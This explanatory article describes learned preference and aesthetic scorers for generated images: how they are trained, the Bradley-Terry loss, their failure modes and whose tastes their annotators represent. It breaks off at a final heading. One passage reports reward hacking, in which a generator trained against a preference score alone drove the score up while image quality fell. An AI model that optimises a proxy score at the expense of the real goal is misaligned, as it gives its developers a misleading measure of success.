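# Learned aesthetic and preference scorers for generated images: what they measure and how they fail

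## What is a learned preference scorer, and what is it used for?

A learned preference scorer is a neural network that takes an image, usually with the text prompt used to generate it, and predicts how much people will like the image as a single number. The best-known examples are PickScore, ImageReward, the Human Preference Score (HPS) series and the LAION aesthetic predictor, all of which first appeared in 2022 or 2023. Developers of image generators use these scorers when human judgment would cost too much or take too long.

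A generator is a model that makes images from a written description, called the prompt. It starts from random noise, so the same prompt yields a different image each time. Suppose a lab wants to know which of two generators is better and has several thousand outputs from each. The direct method is pairwise comparison, in which a person sees the prompt with one image from each generator and picks the better image. The lab repeats this until the win rate stabilizes. With more than two generators, labs often convert the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Each comparison counts as a match, and a generator's rating rises when its images win.

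This works, but it is expensive. For *Imagen 3* (2024), Google's report on its generator of that name, comparing six generators on several aspects of quality took 366,569 ratings from 3,225 people. Each pairing of two generators, on one question and one set of prompts, needed 2,500 ratings, a number the team settled on as a compromise between cost and reliability. Experts are slower still. The team behind *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI models assess generated images, hired 15 of them, capped each at 30 images a day and spent about $15,000. (Those experts also wrote test questions, so a plain preference vote costs less than this.)

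Human judgments also depend on how researchers collect them. In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) asked crowd workers to tell generated images from real ones. The results varied with the task's setup and the workers' motivation, and changed drastically once the workers got feedback on their mistakes.

### Earlier automatic measures

In the same paper, Salimans and colleagues proposed an automatic substitute, the Inception Score. It uses Inception, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. They reasoned that Inception should confidently assign each image in a good generated set to a category, and that the set as a whole should cover many categories. The score therefore measures how much the category probabilities for each image, p(y|x), differ from the average probabilities over the whole set, p(y).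 The formula is exp(mean of KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y))), where KL is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The score ranges from 1 to 1,000.

That formula uses no human opinions, and Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, showed that the score can rise without the images looking more natural. They adjusted the pixels of images from a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, to raise Inception's confidence. The altered images scored about 900, compared with around 10 for real CIFAR-10 photographs, but looked no more natural than the originals.

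Another weakness is that the Inception Score involves no comparison with real images. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, to repair this. To compute it, a researcher runs a set of real images and a set of generated images through Inception and records the features, the long lists of numbers that the network computes on its way to a category. If the real images' features have mean m and covariance C, and the generated images' features have mean m′ and covariance C′, then

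FID = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½).

A lower FID is better, and zero means that the two sets share the same mean and covariance. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) describes FID as still the most popular automatic measure, but warns that it can correlate poorly with human judgment. FID measures a whole set, typically tens of thousands of images, so it can't score a single image, and it doesn't use the prompt. It also no longer separates good generators from real photography. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, point out that real ImageNet photographs held back from training score 1.68. Many recent generators score about 1.5 or better, yet their images remain clearly distinguishable from real ones.

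FID can even contradict people's preferences. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) tested three generators at three values of the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the image, for nine settings in all. For each of 100 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, human judges ranked the nine resulting images. The correlation between the judges' ranking of the settings and FID's was -0.900, close to a complete reversal. Since FID ignores the prompt, one would have expected a correlation near zero. Kirstain and colleagues suspect this happened because high guidance scales give vivid images, which people tend to like but which look less like the amateur photographs in MS-COCO and so get a worse FID.

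Nine settings of three generators is a small sample, and the judges were friends and colleagues of the research team. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared six generators and found a rank correlation of 0.09 between FID and human preferences, which is almost no relation rather than a reversed one. They had first searched for the best guidance value for most of the generators, which would remove much of the effect that Kirstain and colleagues describe. FID was a poor guide to what people liked in both studies. In *ImageReward*, people ranked Openjourney first, but FID ranked it fifth of six.

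Unlike these two measures, CLIPScore takes the prompt into account. It uses CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images and captions from the web. One half of CLIP turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other half turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training moves the two vectors closer together when the image and caption belong together and farther apart when they don't, so the angle between them indicates how well a text fits an image.

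In *CLIPScore* (2021), Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues rescaled the cosine of that angle into a score, 2.5 × max(cos, 0), to grade captions written for existing images. They could process about 4,000 pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card. Researchers have since also used the score to grade images made for existing captions, where it has two weaknesses. First, a good fit does not imply that anyone likes the picture, since a clumsy drawing of a red bicycle fits the words "a red bicycle" perfectly well. Second, the fit is coarse. *Are metrics measuring what they should?* (2022) found that CLIPScore did not detect when the words of captions had been shuffled into nonsense, because word order has little influence on CLIP's text vector.

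*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this coarseness by pairing an image with two captions, only one of them correct. On a test of object positions, CLIP scored the correct caption higher 48.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. PickScore, ImageReward and the second version of HPS scored between 50% and 52% on the same test, so training on human preferences had not fixed the problem.

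### Aesthetic predictors and preference scorers

The Inception Score, FID and CLIPScore all reuse a network trained for another task. To build a learned scorer, developers also collect human judgments of images and train such a network to predict them.

The simplest kind is the aesthetic predictor, which receives only the image. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes the most widely known one, from LAION, an organisation that publishes open image datasets. The model is a single linear layer on top of CLIP's image vector, trained on ratings from 1 to 10 that people gave when asked how much they liked an image. An attractive sunset gets the same score whether the user asked for a sunset or a wiring diagram. Ignoring the prompt is reasonable for photographs collected from the web, which have none, but it is a handicap for scoring generated images. When Kirstain and colleagues used the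 LAION predictor to guess which of two images a user had picked, it did no better than chance.

A preference scorer takes an image and its prompt, and learns from people's choices between images. Kirstain and colleagues collected such choices through a public web app. A user types a prompt, sees two images and picks one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the rejected image, and the user chooses again. The dataset holds more than 500,000 of these judgments, and PickScore is a version of CLIP trained further to predict them. CLIP is its backbone, the pretrained network it is built on. For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues used BLIP, another network trained on captioned images, and paid annotators to rank four to nine images per prompt. Some recent scorers start from a vision-language model, a large language model that also accepts images.

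A preference score has no natural unit. Training determines only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, which translates into a probability that people will choose one image over the other. In the test by Xu and colleagues, the six generators' average ImageReward scores ranged from -1.24 to 0.26, and each average is informative mainly in comparison with the others.

### Four uses

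Comparing generators is the use closest to the lab's original problem. The lab gives every generator the same prompts, scores the outputs and averages each generator's scores. Xu and colleagues did this for six generators, using 100 prompts from real users and ten images per generator per prompt. Ranking the generators by average score gave the same order as the human judges' ranking, though six generators is a small sample and the judges were members of the research team. Because nobody picked the images for their scores, mistakes on individual images tend to cancel over a thousand outputs, as long as they do not systematically favour one generator's style.

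Filtering training data is the second use, and here the score decides which images a future generator will learn from. Schuhmann ran the LAION predictor over 2.37 billion web images with English captions. About 600 million of them, roughly a quarter, scored 5 or higher, and that subset became training data for Stable Diffusion V1. The practice is still current:

- Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, discarded every image below 5.0 from two web collections with more than 2.8 billion images between them. Together with a minimum resolution, this left about 91 million.
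- The developers of *JoyAI-Image* (2026) raised their aesthetic threshold from 3.0 in the first stage of training to 4.6 in later stages.
- The developers of *WeLM-Image* (2026) trained a scorer of their own on pairwise judgments and applied it to a pool of 600 million images.

Averaging offers less protection here, because each image is kept or discarded based on its own score. If a scorer consistently underrates some kind of picture, the next generator will be trained on few examples of it. Still, people made these images without regard to the scorer, and with a moderate threshold the scorer only has to separate better images from worse ones roughly.

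In best-of-n selection, a more demanding use, the developer generates n images for one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Kirstain and colleagues tried this with n = 100, using five random starting points and 20 variations on the wording of each prompt, some with added phrases such as "award-winning". Human judges preferred the image with the highest PickScore to an ordinary output for the unaltered prompt in 71.4% of cases. They preferred it to a random image from the reworded prompts in 82.0% of cases, which suggests that the extra phrases did more harm than good on average and that the selection made up for it. They preferred it to the image the LAION predictor scored highest in 85.1% of cases.

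When best-of-n selection keeps one image in a hundred, the scorer has to be accurate at the top of its range, because the user sees only the highest-scoring image. That image may be the best of the hundred, or it may be a fairly good one that the scorer overrates. The second case becomes more likely as n, the number of candidate images, grows. A scorer that sorts typical images well can still be unreliable among the images it scores highest.

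The most demanding use of a scorer is as a reward model in training. The developer adjusts the generator so that its images score higher, rather than picking among finished images. Su and colleagues write the usual goal as maximising the expected score minus β times a penalty, where the penalty grows as the generator drifts from its original behaviour and β sets the penalty's weight. Xu and colleagues used ImageReward in a version of this training, partly because generating many images and discarding most of them is wasteful.

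A recent large-scale example comes from Arena, a company that runs a public leaderboard where users vote between the outputs of competing models. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a preference scorer on about five million of those votes, covering more than 100 generators. They used it as part of the reward to further train FLUX.2-dev, a strong existing generator. On the leaderboard, the new version rated 69 Elo points above the old one, enough to win about 60% of direct comparisons.

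It matters that the preference score was only part of the reward. When Ban and colleagues trained against that score alone, it kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell, an example of reward hacking. Web photographs and the candidates in a best-of-100 draw exist before they are scored, but training makes thousands of small adjustments that push the generator toward whatever scores highly, including kinds of images that no annotator ever judged.

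### Three things a score might stand for

Strictly speaking, a preference score predicts the choices of a particular group of people, the annotators. ImageReward's annotators worked through a data annotation company and ranked images according to written guidelines. The criteria were how well the image fits the prompt, whether it is free of defects such as malformed bodies, and whether it is harmless. The guidelines also covered how to settle conflicts between these criteria. A high ImageReward score therefore predicts that people trained on those guidelines would rank the image highly.

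A lab preparing a generator for the general public usually wants to know what most people would choose. Inferring this from annotators' choices requires assuming that those choices resemble everyone else's. The Pick-a-Pic team recruited users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. This attracted people with a real interest in making images, which Kirstain and colleagues count as a strength of the data, but they are not a cross-section of the public.

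An individual user's preferences are different again, because a prompt captures only some of what the user has in mind. Kirstain and colleagues showed outside judges the prompt and the two images, but not what the user intended, and asked them to guess which image the user had picked. Under a scoring rule that gives half credit for some ties, the judges scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing. Careless clicks by users may explain some of the shortfall, but some of it must come from wishes the prompt didn't express.

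More votes of the same kind would not help a standard preference scorer account for individual taste, because it receives only an image and a prompt, with no information about the person asking. If two people type "a lighthouse in a storm", one wanting a picture-book illustration and the other a convincing photograph, the scorer must give each image the same score for both of them. *DyCoRM* (2026) tries to address this by scoring images against criteria that change with the user and the task, and uses the method to select images for individual users.

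## How are the scorers built and trained?

The scorers differ in their backbones, the images people judged, and the loss, which is the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Of these, the loss most affects what a score means, and most preference scorers use the same one.

### From choices to scores

An aesthetic predictor has the simplest loss, which is the squared difference between the model's output and the average rating people gave the image. An output of 6.2 is an estimate of the image's average rating on the scale the raters used.

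Choices between two images come with no scale. To get scores from them, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. The model assigns each image a positive strength s and assumes that image 1 beats image 2 with probability s₁/(s₁ + s₂). An image three times as strong as its rival wins three times out of four. A network's output can be negative, so developers treat it as the logarithm of the strength. With s = exp(r), where r is the score,

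P(1 beats 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))) = σ(r₁ − r₂).

The sigmoid function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of zero gives 50%, one point gives 73% and two points give 88%. Because each image gets a single score, if image A beats B by one point and B beats C by one point, A must beat C by two. The scorer therefore cannot represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which people can have when they weigh several qualities at once.

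Training looks for the scores that make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. For a pair in which someone chose image w over image l, the loss is

−log σ(r_w − r_l).

If the chosen image leads by one point, the loss is 0.31. If it trails by one point, the loss is 1.31. The strength of the correction equals the probability that the network gave to the rejected image, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Pairs that the network gets wrong therefore have the most influence on training, including pairs where the annotator clicked on the wrong image by mistake.

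ImageReward uses exactly this loss. Kirstain and colleagues needed a slightly more general form for PickScore, because their users could also declare a tie. They write each judgment as two target probabilities: [1, 0] if the user picked the first image, [0, 1] for the second and [0.5, 0.5] for a tie. The loss measures how far the predicted probabilities q are from the targets p:

loss = p₁(log p₁ − log q₁) + p₂(log p₂ − log q₂).

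When the user made a clear choice, one term of the loss is zero and the other equals −log σ(r_w − r_l). Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) prove this equivalence in *HPSv3*, the paper on the third Human Preference Score. For a tie, the loss is zero only when the two scores are equal, so training on a tie moves them closer together.

### A worked example

Like CLIP, PickScore compares a text vector with an image vector. Its score is

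score = T × (text vector · image vector).

Both vectors have length 1, so their inner product is the cosine of the angle between them. T is a learned number called the temperature.

Suppose the prompt is "a lighthouse in a storm", and two images have similarities of 0.22 and 0.21 with it. Multiplying by a temperature of 100 gives scores of 22 and 21. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a person picks the first image is σ(1), or about 73%. Without the temperature, the difference would be 0.01 and the prediction 50.2%. With a temperature of 50, the scores would be 11 and 10.5, and the prediction 62%.

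Each scorer has its own scale, so a score of 22 can't be interpreted without knowing that scale. Stable Diffusion 2.0 averages about 27 in the benchmark that Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) published with *Human Preference Score v2*, but -0.24 in the benchmark by Ma and colleagues. The two benchmarks use different prompts, but most of the gap comes from the scales. All 20 generators in the first benchmark fall between about 23 and 28, while the 11 in the second range from -0.24 to 10.55.

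Even within one scorer, only score differences between images for the same prompt are meaningful. In the same example, adding 5 to the score of every lighthouse image changes 22 and 21 to 27 and 26. The difference is still 1, so the prediction is still 73% and the loss does not change. Both images in every training pair share a prompt, so no pair compares a good lighthouse with a mediocre sunset. In practice, the network uses the same weights for all prompts, which keeps the offsets between prompts from being arbitrary, but the training data do not determine them.

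Each prompt's offset doesn't affect comparisons between generators on identical prompts, since it shifts all their scores equally. But applying a single cutoff, say 21, to images with different prompts will remove more images for some prompts than for others, for reasons unrelated to people's preferences.

### The scorers of 2022 and 2023

Schuhmann trained the first LAION aesthetic predictor on 5,000 rated images. The widely used version, also from 2022, was trained on three collections: photographs from an online competition, images from early text-to-image generators, and logos. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), who audited the predictor in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, count 428,632 training images, about 60% of them competition photographs. They also point out that the collections measure different things, although the predictor treats all the ratings as one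 scale. Competition voters judged each photograph against a set theme, so their votes are comparable only within that theme, while the other raters gave absolute scores.

The trained part of the predictor has about 928,000 parameters in a copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, ttj's *sac-logos-ava1-l14-linearMSE*, compared with several hundred million in the CLIP network that supplies its input. Those parameters form several linear layers, which together are equivalent to one weighted sum of the numbers in CLIP's image vector. Schuhmann also tried networks that could learn more complicated relationships. Some predicted the ratings slightly better, but he kept the linear version because he preferred the look of the web images it ranked highest.

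*Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, March 2023) introduced the first Human Preference Score, or HPS. The data came from a Discord channel where a bot ran Stable Diffusion. A user typed a prompt, received several images and sent one back for refinement. The chat log yielded 25,205 such choices among 98,807 images, usually one out of four. A choice of one in four shows that the user preferred that image to the other three, but does not rank those three.

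The team then trained CLIP to raise the similarity between a prompt and the chosen image and to lower it for the rejected ones. They changed only the last ten layers of the image encoder and the last six of the text encoder. The score is 100 times the cosine similarity between the prompt and image embeddings.

Ranking several images for the same prompt yields more training pairs than choosing between two. ImageReward's annotators ranked up to nine images per prompt, and a full ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Their rankings for 8,878 prompts produced 136,892 pairs. The images came from DiffusionDB, a public collection of Stable Diffusion outputs and their prompts.

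ImageReward also uses a different backbone, BLIP. CLIP compares text and image only at the end, while BLIP combines them inside the network through cross-attention, which lets the representation of each word draw on the relevant parts of the image. A small additional network then converts the result into a score. In a test by Xu and colleagues, a BLIP version trained on an eighth of the data was as accurate as a CLIP version trained on all of it.

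The model quickly overfitted, learning peculiarities of the training pairs that did not carry over to new ones. This is a natural risk when a large network is trained on fewer than 9,000 prompts, each in about 15 pairs. To fix this, the team froze 70% of the backbone's transformer layers, leaving them as they were before training. Accuracy still depended heavily on the learning rate and batch size, so the team searched systematically for good values.

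PickScore, from May 2023, had over four times as many comparisons. Its training set contains 583,747 judgments on 37,523 prompts, with images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and variants of Stable Diffusion XL. The backbone is CLIP-H, a larger version of CLIP. Training took 4,000 steps of 128 examples each, or 512,000 examples, which is less than one pass through the set. It finished in under an hour on eight A100 graphics processors, so a scorer of this type takes very little compute to train once the judgments exist.

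Some prompts appear in this dataset far more often than others, because the app kept offering new images until the user changed the prompt. According to Wu and colleagues, 34.9% of the examples use prompts that occur more than 50 times, although these make up only 4.7% of distinct prompts. To keep a few persistent users' prompts from dominating, Kirstain and colleagues weighted each example in inverse proportion to its prompt's frequency.

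Pick-a-Pic also tested a loss closer to CLIP's original one, in which the chosen image had to beat the images for all other prompts in the batch as well as the rejected image for the same prompt. Accuracy dropped from 70.5% to 65.2%. A likely reason is that CLIP can already tell an image that fits the prompt from an unrelated one, so the extra comparisons drew training away from learning which of two fitting images people prefer.

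HPS v2 followed in June 2023 with the same backbone size and nearly the same recipe, and differed mainly in its data. Wu and colleagues argued that earlier datasets consisted almost entirely of images from Stable Diffusion and its variants, so nobody could tell whether scorers trained on them would work on other images. Their dataset combines images from nine generators of different kinds with real photographs from MS-COCO. The training portion includes only four of the generators, leaving five for testing the scorer on unfamiliar output.

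The team also cleaned the prompts by having ChatGPT rewrite each one as a plain sentence. In DiffusionDB, about 15% of prompts name the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% mention ArtStation, a portfolio site. Users add such words because they change Stable Diffusion's style, but another generator may not respond to them. The finished dataset has 798,090 pairwise choices. The 645,090 used for training come from 107,515 groups of four images, with each group ranked by one annotator.

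### Several criteria and larger backbones

The preference scorers described so far all learned one overall judgment. For *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to judge each of 918,315 pairs on aesthetics, quality of detail, fit with the prompt, and overall preference. Their Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS) starts from CLIP-H and takes the criterion as a third input, alongside the image and the prompt.

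Each criterion is given as a short list of words. The list for aesthetics includes "light", "color" and "clarity", and the list for detail includes "face", "hands" and "texture". The network measures how closely each word of the prompt relates to the list and masks the unrelated ones, so only the relevant words affect the comparison with the image. The loss is PickScore's, summed over the four criteria.

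VisionReward goes further in the same direction. Its paper, by Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) and titled *VisionReward*, shares its lead author with *ImageReward*. The team trained CogVLM2, a vision-language model, to answer 61 yes-or-no questions about an image. The training answers came from annotators, who supplied about three million of them on 48,000 images. The score is a weighted sum,

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₁x₆₁,

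where x is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The team fitted the weights by logistic regression on 44,000 pairs for which human choices were available. Since the regression predicts the choice from the difference between two images' answers, it is the Bradley-Terry model again, this time with 61 readable inputs. A user can see which answers lowered an image's score, which is impossible with PickScore.

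*Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) introduces UnifiedReward, a vision-language model that answers in text. Depending on the instruction, it outputs either a score for one image or a sentence stating which of two images is better. Training uses cross-entropy instead of the Bradley-Terry loss. Cross-entropy is the usual loss for language models, and it trains the model to give a high probability to each word of the correct answer.

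UnifiedReward's training set pools about 236,000 examples from existing datasets. About 69,000 concern generated images, and the rest concern videos or answers to questions about images. The team did not convert the datasets' ratings to a common range, so even the scale of a score depends on the instruction. When UnifiedReward compares images in pairs, it does not score each image, so it could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

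HPSv3, also from 2025, returns to a numerical score but uses a much larger backbone, the seven-billion-parameter vision-language model Qwen2-VL. It also replaces the single score by a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a mean m and a spread s. The mean is the network's best estimate, and the spread expresses its uncertainty. To predict a choice, Ma and colleagues average the Bradley-Terry probability over both curves:

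P(1 beats 2) = average of σ(r₁ − r₂), with r₁ drawn from N(m₁, s₁) and r₂ from N(m₂, s₂).

Suppose the scores of 22 and 21 in the lighthouse example are now means. If both spreads are zero, the prediction is 73%, as before. If both spreads are 1, it falls to about 68%, and if both are 3, to about 59%. The spreads are meant to limit the damage from inconsistent or mistaken annotations. A network that gives point scores can reduce its loss on such pairs only by changing the scores, but HPSv3 can also widen the spreads.

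The Gaussian raised accuracy only modestly, from 76.3% to 76.9% on the test pairs of HPSv3's own dataset. Its largest gain on any of four test sets was 2.2 points, on Pick-a-Pic. The backbone mattered far more. On HPSv3's own test pairs, a version built on CLIP reached only 63.5%, and one built on a two-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL reached 66.3%. That improvement required more hardware, and training HPSv3 took 48 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

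| Scorer | Backbone | Images judged | Human judgments | What training fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor (2022) | CLIP-L | Competition photographs, generated images, logos | Ratings of about 429,000 images | Average rating |
| HPS (2023) | CLIP-L | Stable Diffusion | 25,205 choices, mostly one of four | Chosen image over the others |
| ImageReward (2023) | BLIP | Stable Diffusion, from DiffusionDB | 136,892 pairs | Bradley-Terry |
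| PickScore (2023) | CLIP-H | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL variants, Dreamlike Photoreal | 583,747 pairs | Bradley-Terry with ties |
| HPS v2 (2023) | CLIP-H | Nine generators, MS-COCO photographs | 798,090 pairs | Bradley-Terry |
| MPS (2024) | CLIP-H with cross-attention | Nine generators | 918,315 pairs, four judgments each | Bradley-Terry with ties, per criterion |
| VisionReward (2024) | CogVLM2 | Images from the ImageReward, HPS v2 and Pick-a-Pic datasets | 3 million yes/no answers, 44,000 pairs | Answers, then Bradley-Terry weights |
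| UnifiedReward (2025) | Vision-language model | Pooled from existing datasets | 236,000 examples, 69,000 on generated images | Wording of the verdict |
| HPSv3 (2025) | Qwen2-VL-7B | 16 generators, selected photographs | 1.17 million pairs, plus older datasets | Bradley-Terry with Gaussian scores |

The newer scorers have not replaced the older ones. Taylor and colleagues describe the LAION predictor as still widely used to filter training data and evaluate generated images, and LAION had not released a successor as of January 2026. Su and colleagues tested PickScore, ImageReward and HPS v2, among other scorers, in 2026. The older scorers probably remain appealing partly because a CLIP-sized model scores images quickly on modest hardware, which matters when a training run has to score huge numbers of them. Companies with enough users can also train their own scorers, as Arena did.

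### What the design leaves out

A single score has to combine how well an image fits the prompt, how good it looks and whether its details are correct. Suppose someone asks for three cats on a sofa. One image shows three cats in dull light, and another shows two cats, beautifully lit. Whichever image scores higher, you can't tell from the scores whether the lighting or the missing cat decided it.

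This matters because the criteria often disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained a network of PickScore's design on their own data. It predicted overall preference correctly 71% of the time, and aesthetics and prompt fit about equally well, but it predicted judgments of detail only 57% of the time, not far above chance. With cross-attention and the criterion as an input, accuracy on detail rose to 85%. So the images contained the necessary information, but the single score mostly failed to reflect it. VisionReward keeps the criteria separate for longer, but it also adds them up in the end, so enough points for attractive lighting can make up for a deformed hand.

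Small defects may be lost when an image is shrunk for scoring. The CLIP versions behind HPS, PickScore and HPS v2 take images of 224 by 224 pixels, while current generators commonly produce 1,024 by 1,024. Shrinking the larger size to the smaller leaves about 5% of the pixels. A hand 60 pixels wide becomes 13 pixels wide, slightly less than one of the 14-pixel squares into which CLIP divides the image. A sixth finger that a person would notice at full size nearly disappears from the scorer's input. HPSv3 works at 448 by 448 pixels, which keeps about 19%. Wu and colleagues list resolution as a limitation of their work because they did not study how it affects people's preferences.

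The score also can't distinguish disagreement between people from indifference. If half the annotators strongly prefer one image and half strongly prefer the other, the best prediction is 50%, so the images get equal scores, just as they would if everyone found them indistinguishable. HPSv3's Gaussian doesn't solve this, because two curves with the same mean give 50% whatever their spreads. The distinction matters because an image that divides people calls for a different decision from one that leaves them indifferent.

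Some datasets remove the disagreement even earlier. Only one annotator ranked each group of images in HPS v2's training portion, so the data records no disagreement between annotators. Ma and colleagues collected 9 to 19 opinions per pair for most of their data, but trained only on pairs where a confidence measure based on those opinions reached 0.95. This removes close calls as well as careless labels. The competition photographs used to train the LAION predictor have about 200 votes each. Their original curators kept the full distribution of votes, having found that divisive photographs tended to be unconventional, but the predictor was trained only on the averages, as Taylor and colleagues note.

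### Scorers built from other scorers

Several of the nine scorers also share training data, so they are not fully independent. Nearly half of HPSv3's final training mix, 720,000 of 1.52 million pairs, comes from the datasets behind HPS v2, PickScore and ImageReward. VisionReward drew its images from the same three sources, and part of UnifiedReward's data comes from the HPS series. Any systematic error in an early dataset can carry over to the later scorers that reuse it.

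For HPSv3, earlier models also helped decide what went into the data. Ma and colleagues wanted excellent photographs as an upper limit of quality, which the older datasets lacked. They collected about five million images from the internet and planned to select the best with an aesthetic predictor. They found that LAION's open predictor was strongly biased toward oil paintings, so they trained a replacement of similar design on 20,000 newly annotated images. They discarded everything that scored below 4.0 and kept the top 10% in each subject category, which left 57,759 photographs. A vision-language model then captioned these, and generators made competing images from the captions.

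People still judged the resulting pairs, but the predictor's ratings determined which images they saw. A grainy street photograph with a poor rating could not enter the dataset as an example of excellence, so no annotator could choose it. Retraining removed one known bias, but any biases in taste in the 20,000 annotations now affect which photographs HPSv3 rates highly.

Ma and colleagues trained a second model on a hand-picked set of high-quality pairs and used it to filter the older human judgments in HPS v2. They then drew 250,000 pairs from those that passed the filter. If such a filter favours pairs where the model agrees with the annotator, it removes errors but also sound judgments that the model has not learned to predict, so a scorer trained on the remaining pairs will look more consistent than people are.

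The LAION predictor also affects the later scorers indirectly. It was used to select the training images for the first version of Stable Diffusion, whose outputs make up much of the training data for HPS, ImageReward and HPS v2. Annotators for those scorers chose freely between the images they were shown, but many of those images came from a generator trained on the predictor's selection.

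## Whose preferences do the scorers learn?

A small number of people rated many of the images that the LAION aesthetic predictor learned from. Taylor and colleagues traced the ratings through code repositories, dataset files and an unlisted YouTube video in which LAION's founder, Schuhmann, explains how he built the predictor.

The competition photographs, about 60% of the total, come from DPChallenge, an English-language site whose members enter and judge the competitions. Researchers copied the images and votes in 2012 without the members' consent. Taylor and colleagues infer that most voters were western, because less than a third of the world's population was online at the time, and most of those people were in western countries.

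Another 34% are generated images from Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a dataset of images that 294 AI enthusiasts made and rated through a Discord bot. The 50 most active gave 87.4% of the ratings. The dataset's creators did not survey these volunteers. They assume that most live in the United States or Europe, and warn that their taste will lean toward "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". The remaining 6% are logos and similar images, which 18 LAION volunteers rated.

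A typical image in the two smaller collections has a single rating, while a typical photograph has about 200. The predictor is trained only on each image's average rating, so one enthusiast's opinion of a generated image counts as much as the average opinion of 200 photographers. By a rough calculation, 50 people supplied the ratings for about 30% of the training images.

Schuhmann's own taste also shaped the predictor. He gave none of the collections extra weight because he liked the results best that way, and he chose the linear model for similar reasons. Taylor and colleagues suspect that this history helps explain why the predictor favours realistic landscapes and portraits.

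### Paid annotators and app users

We know more about the annotators for HPS v2. Wu and colleagues employed 57 contractors, 50 to rank images and seven to check the rankings. Thirty-two were women and 25 were men. Thirty-seven were aged 25 to 35, 13 were younger and only seven were older. Most had been to college, but none had specialised training in art appreciation.

The contractors' instructions asked for both "universal and personal aesthetic appeal". They were to prefer an attractive image to a badly distorted one even if the distorted one fitted the prompt better, and to use the prompt to decide only when two images looked about equally good. Wu and colleagues do not give the contractors' nationalities, but they paid 20 yuan an hour and warned that machine translation might garble names in the prompts, so the contractors were probably in China and judging English prompts in translation.

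ImageReward's annotators also worked from translations. The guidelines mention Chinese translations of the prompts and advise annotators to search the web for any Western terms or artists they don't recognise. When a prompt asked for a particular illustrator's style, the annotator may have only just looked that illustrator up. Xu and colleagues report that 95.8% of the annotators had at least a college-level education, but give no ages, genders or nationalities.

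The same guidelines usually rank fidelity (freedom from errors) and harmlessness above fit with the prompt. They give three examples of errors: Spider-Man with more than two legs, a unicorn with several horns, and a person eating noodles with their hands. The first two are mistakes about the subject, but the third concerns table manners, so an annotator who followed the rule would mark down a picture that someone with other customs might find ordinary.

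Pick-a-Pic's users had no such guidelines. The training set contains judgments from 4,375 users, an average of about 133 each. Kirstain and colleagues required a Gmail or Discord login and banned people who generated explicit content, ran several copies of the app at once or judged implausibly fast. The dataset includes anonymised user IDs, so researchers can study how consistent one person's choices are. They can't compare men with women or one country with another, because the paper reports no demographic data.

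The same gap affects the original HPS. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, report that the HPS dataset draws on 2,659 users, all from Discord.

For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues first had 20 professional artists judge 600 pairs of images. Prospective annotators then had to match the artists' answers on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set. The artists agreed with one another 80% of the time, about the same as the pass mark.

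Women made up 56% of the annotators, and 89% of all annotators were aged 18 to 40. They included students, freelancers, artists, teachers and engineers. Ma and colleagues consider this group well suited to capturing the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers", a narrower aim than capturing human preferences in general. Annotators were told to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics, among other things, and not to judge by fit with the prompt alone. The demographic figures do not cover the Midjourney users on Discord who supplied 150,000 of the training pairs.

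| Scorer | Who judged | What they were to value | Demographic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | Competition photographers, 294 AI enthusiasts, 18 volunteers | Fit with a competition theme, or liking | None |
| HPS | 2,659 Discord users | Own preference | None |
| ImageReward | Staff recruited through an annotation company | Fidelity and harmlessness, then usually prompt fit | Education |
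| PickScore | 4,375 app users | Own preference | None |
| HPS v2 | 57 contractors | Looks first, then prompt fit | Age, gender, education, employment |
| HPSv3 | Annotators who passed the artists' test, plus Midjourney users | Detail, artistry, aesthetics, prompt fit | Age, gender and some occupations, for annotators only |

Even where demographic data exist, they describe the annotators as a group. Wu and colleagues did not record which annotator made which choice, so nobody can use their dataset to check whether the men and women among the 57 annotators preferred different images.

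### How filters narrow the range of taste

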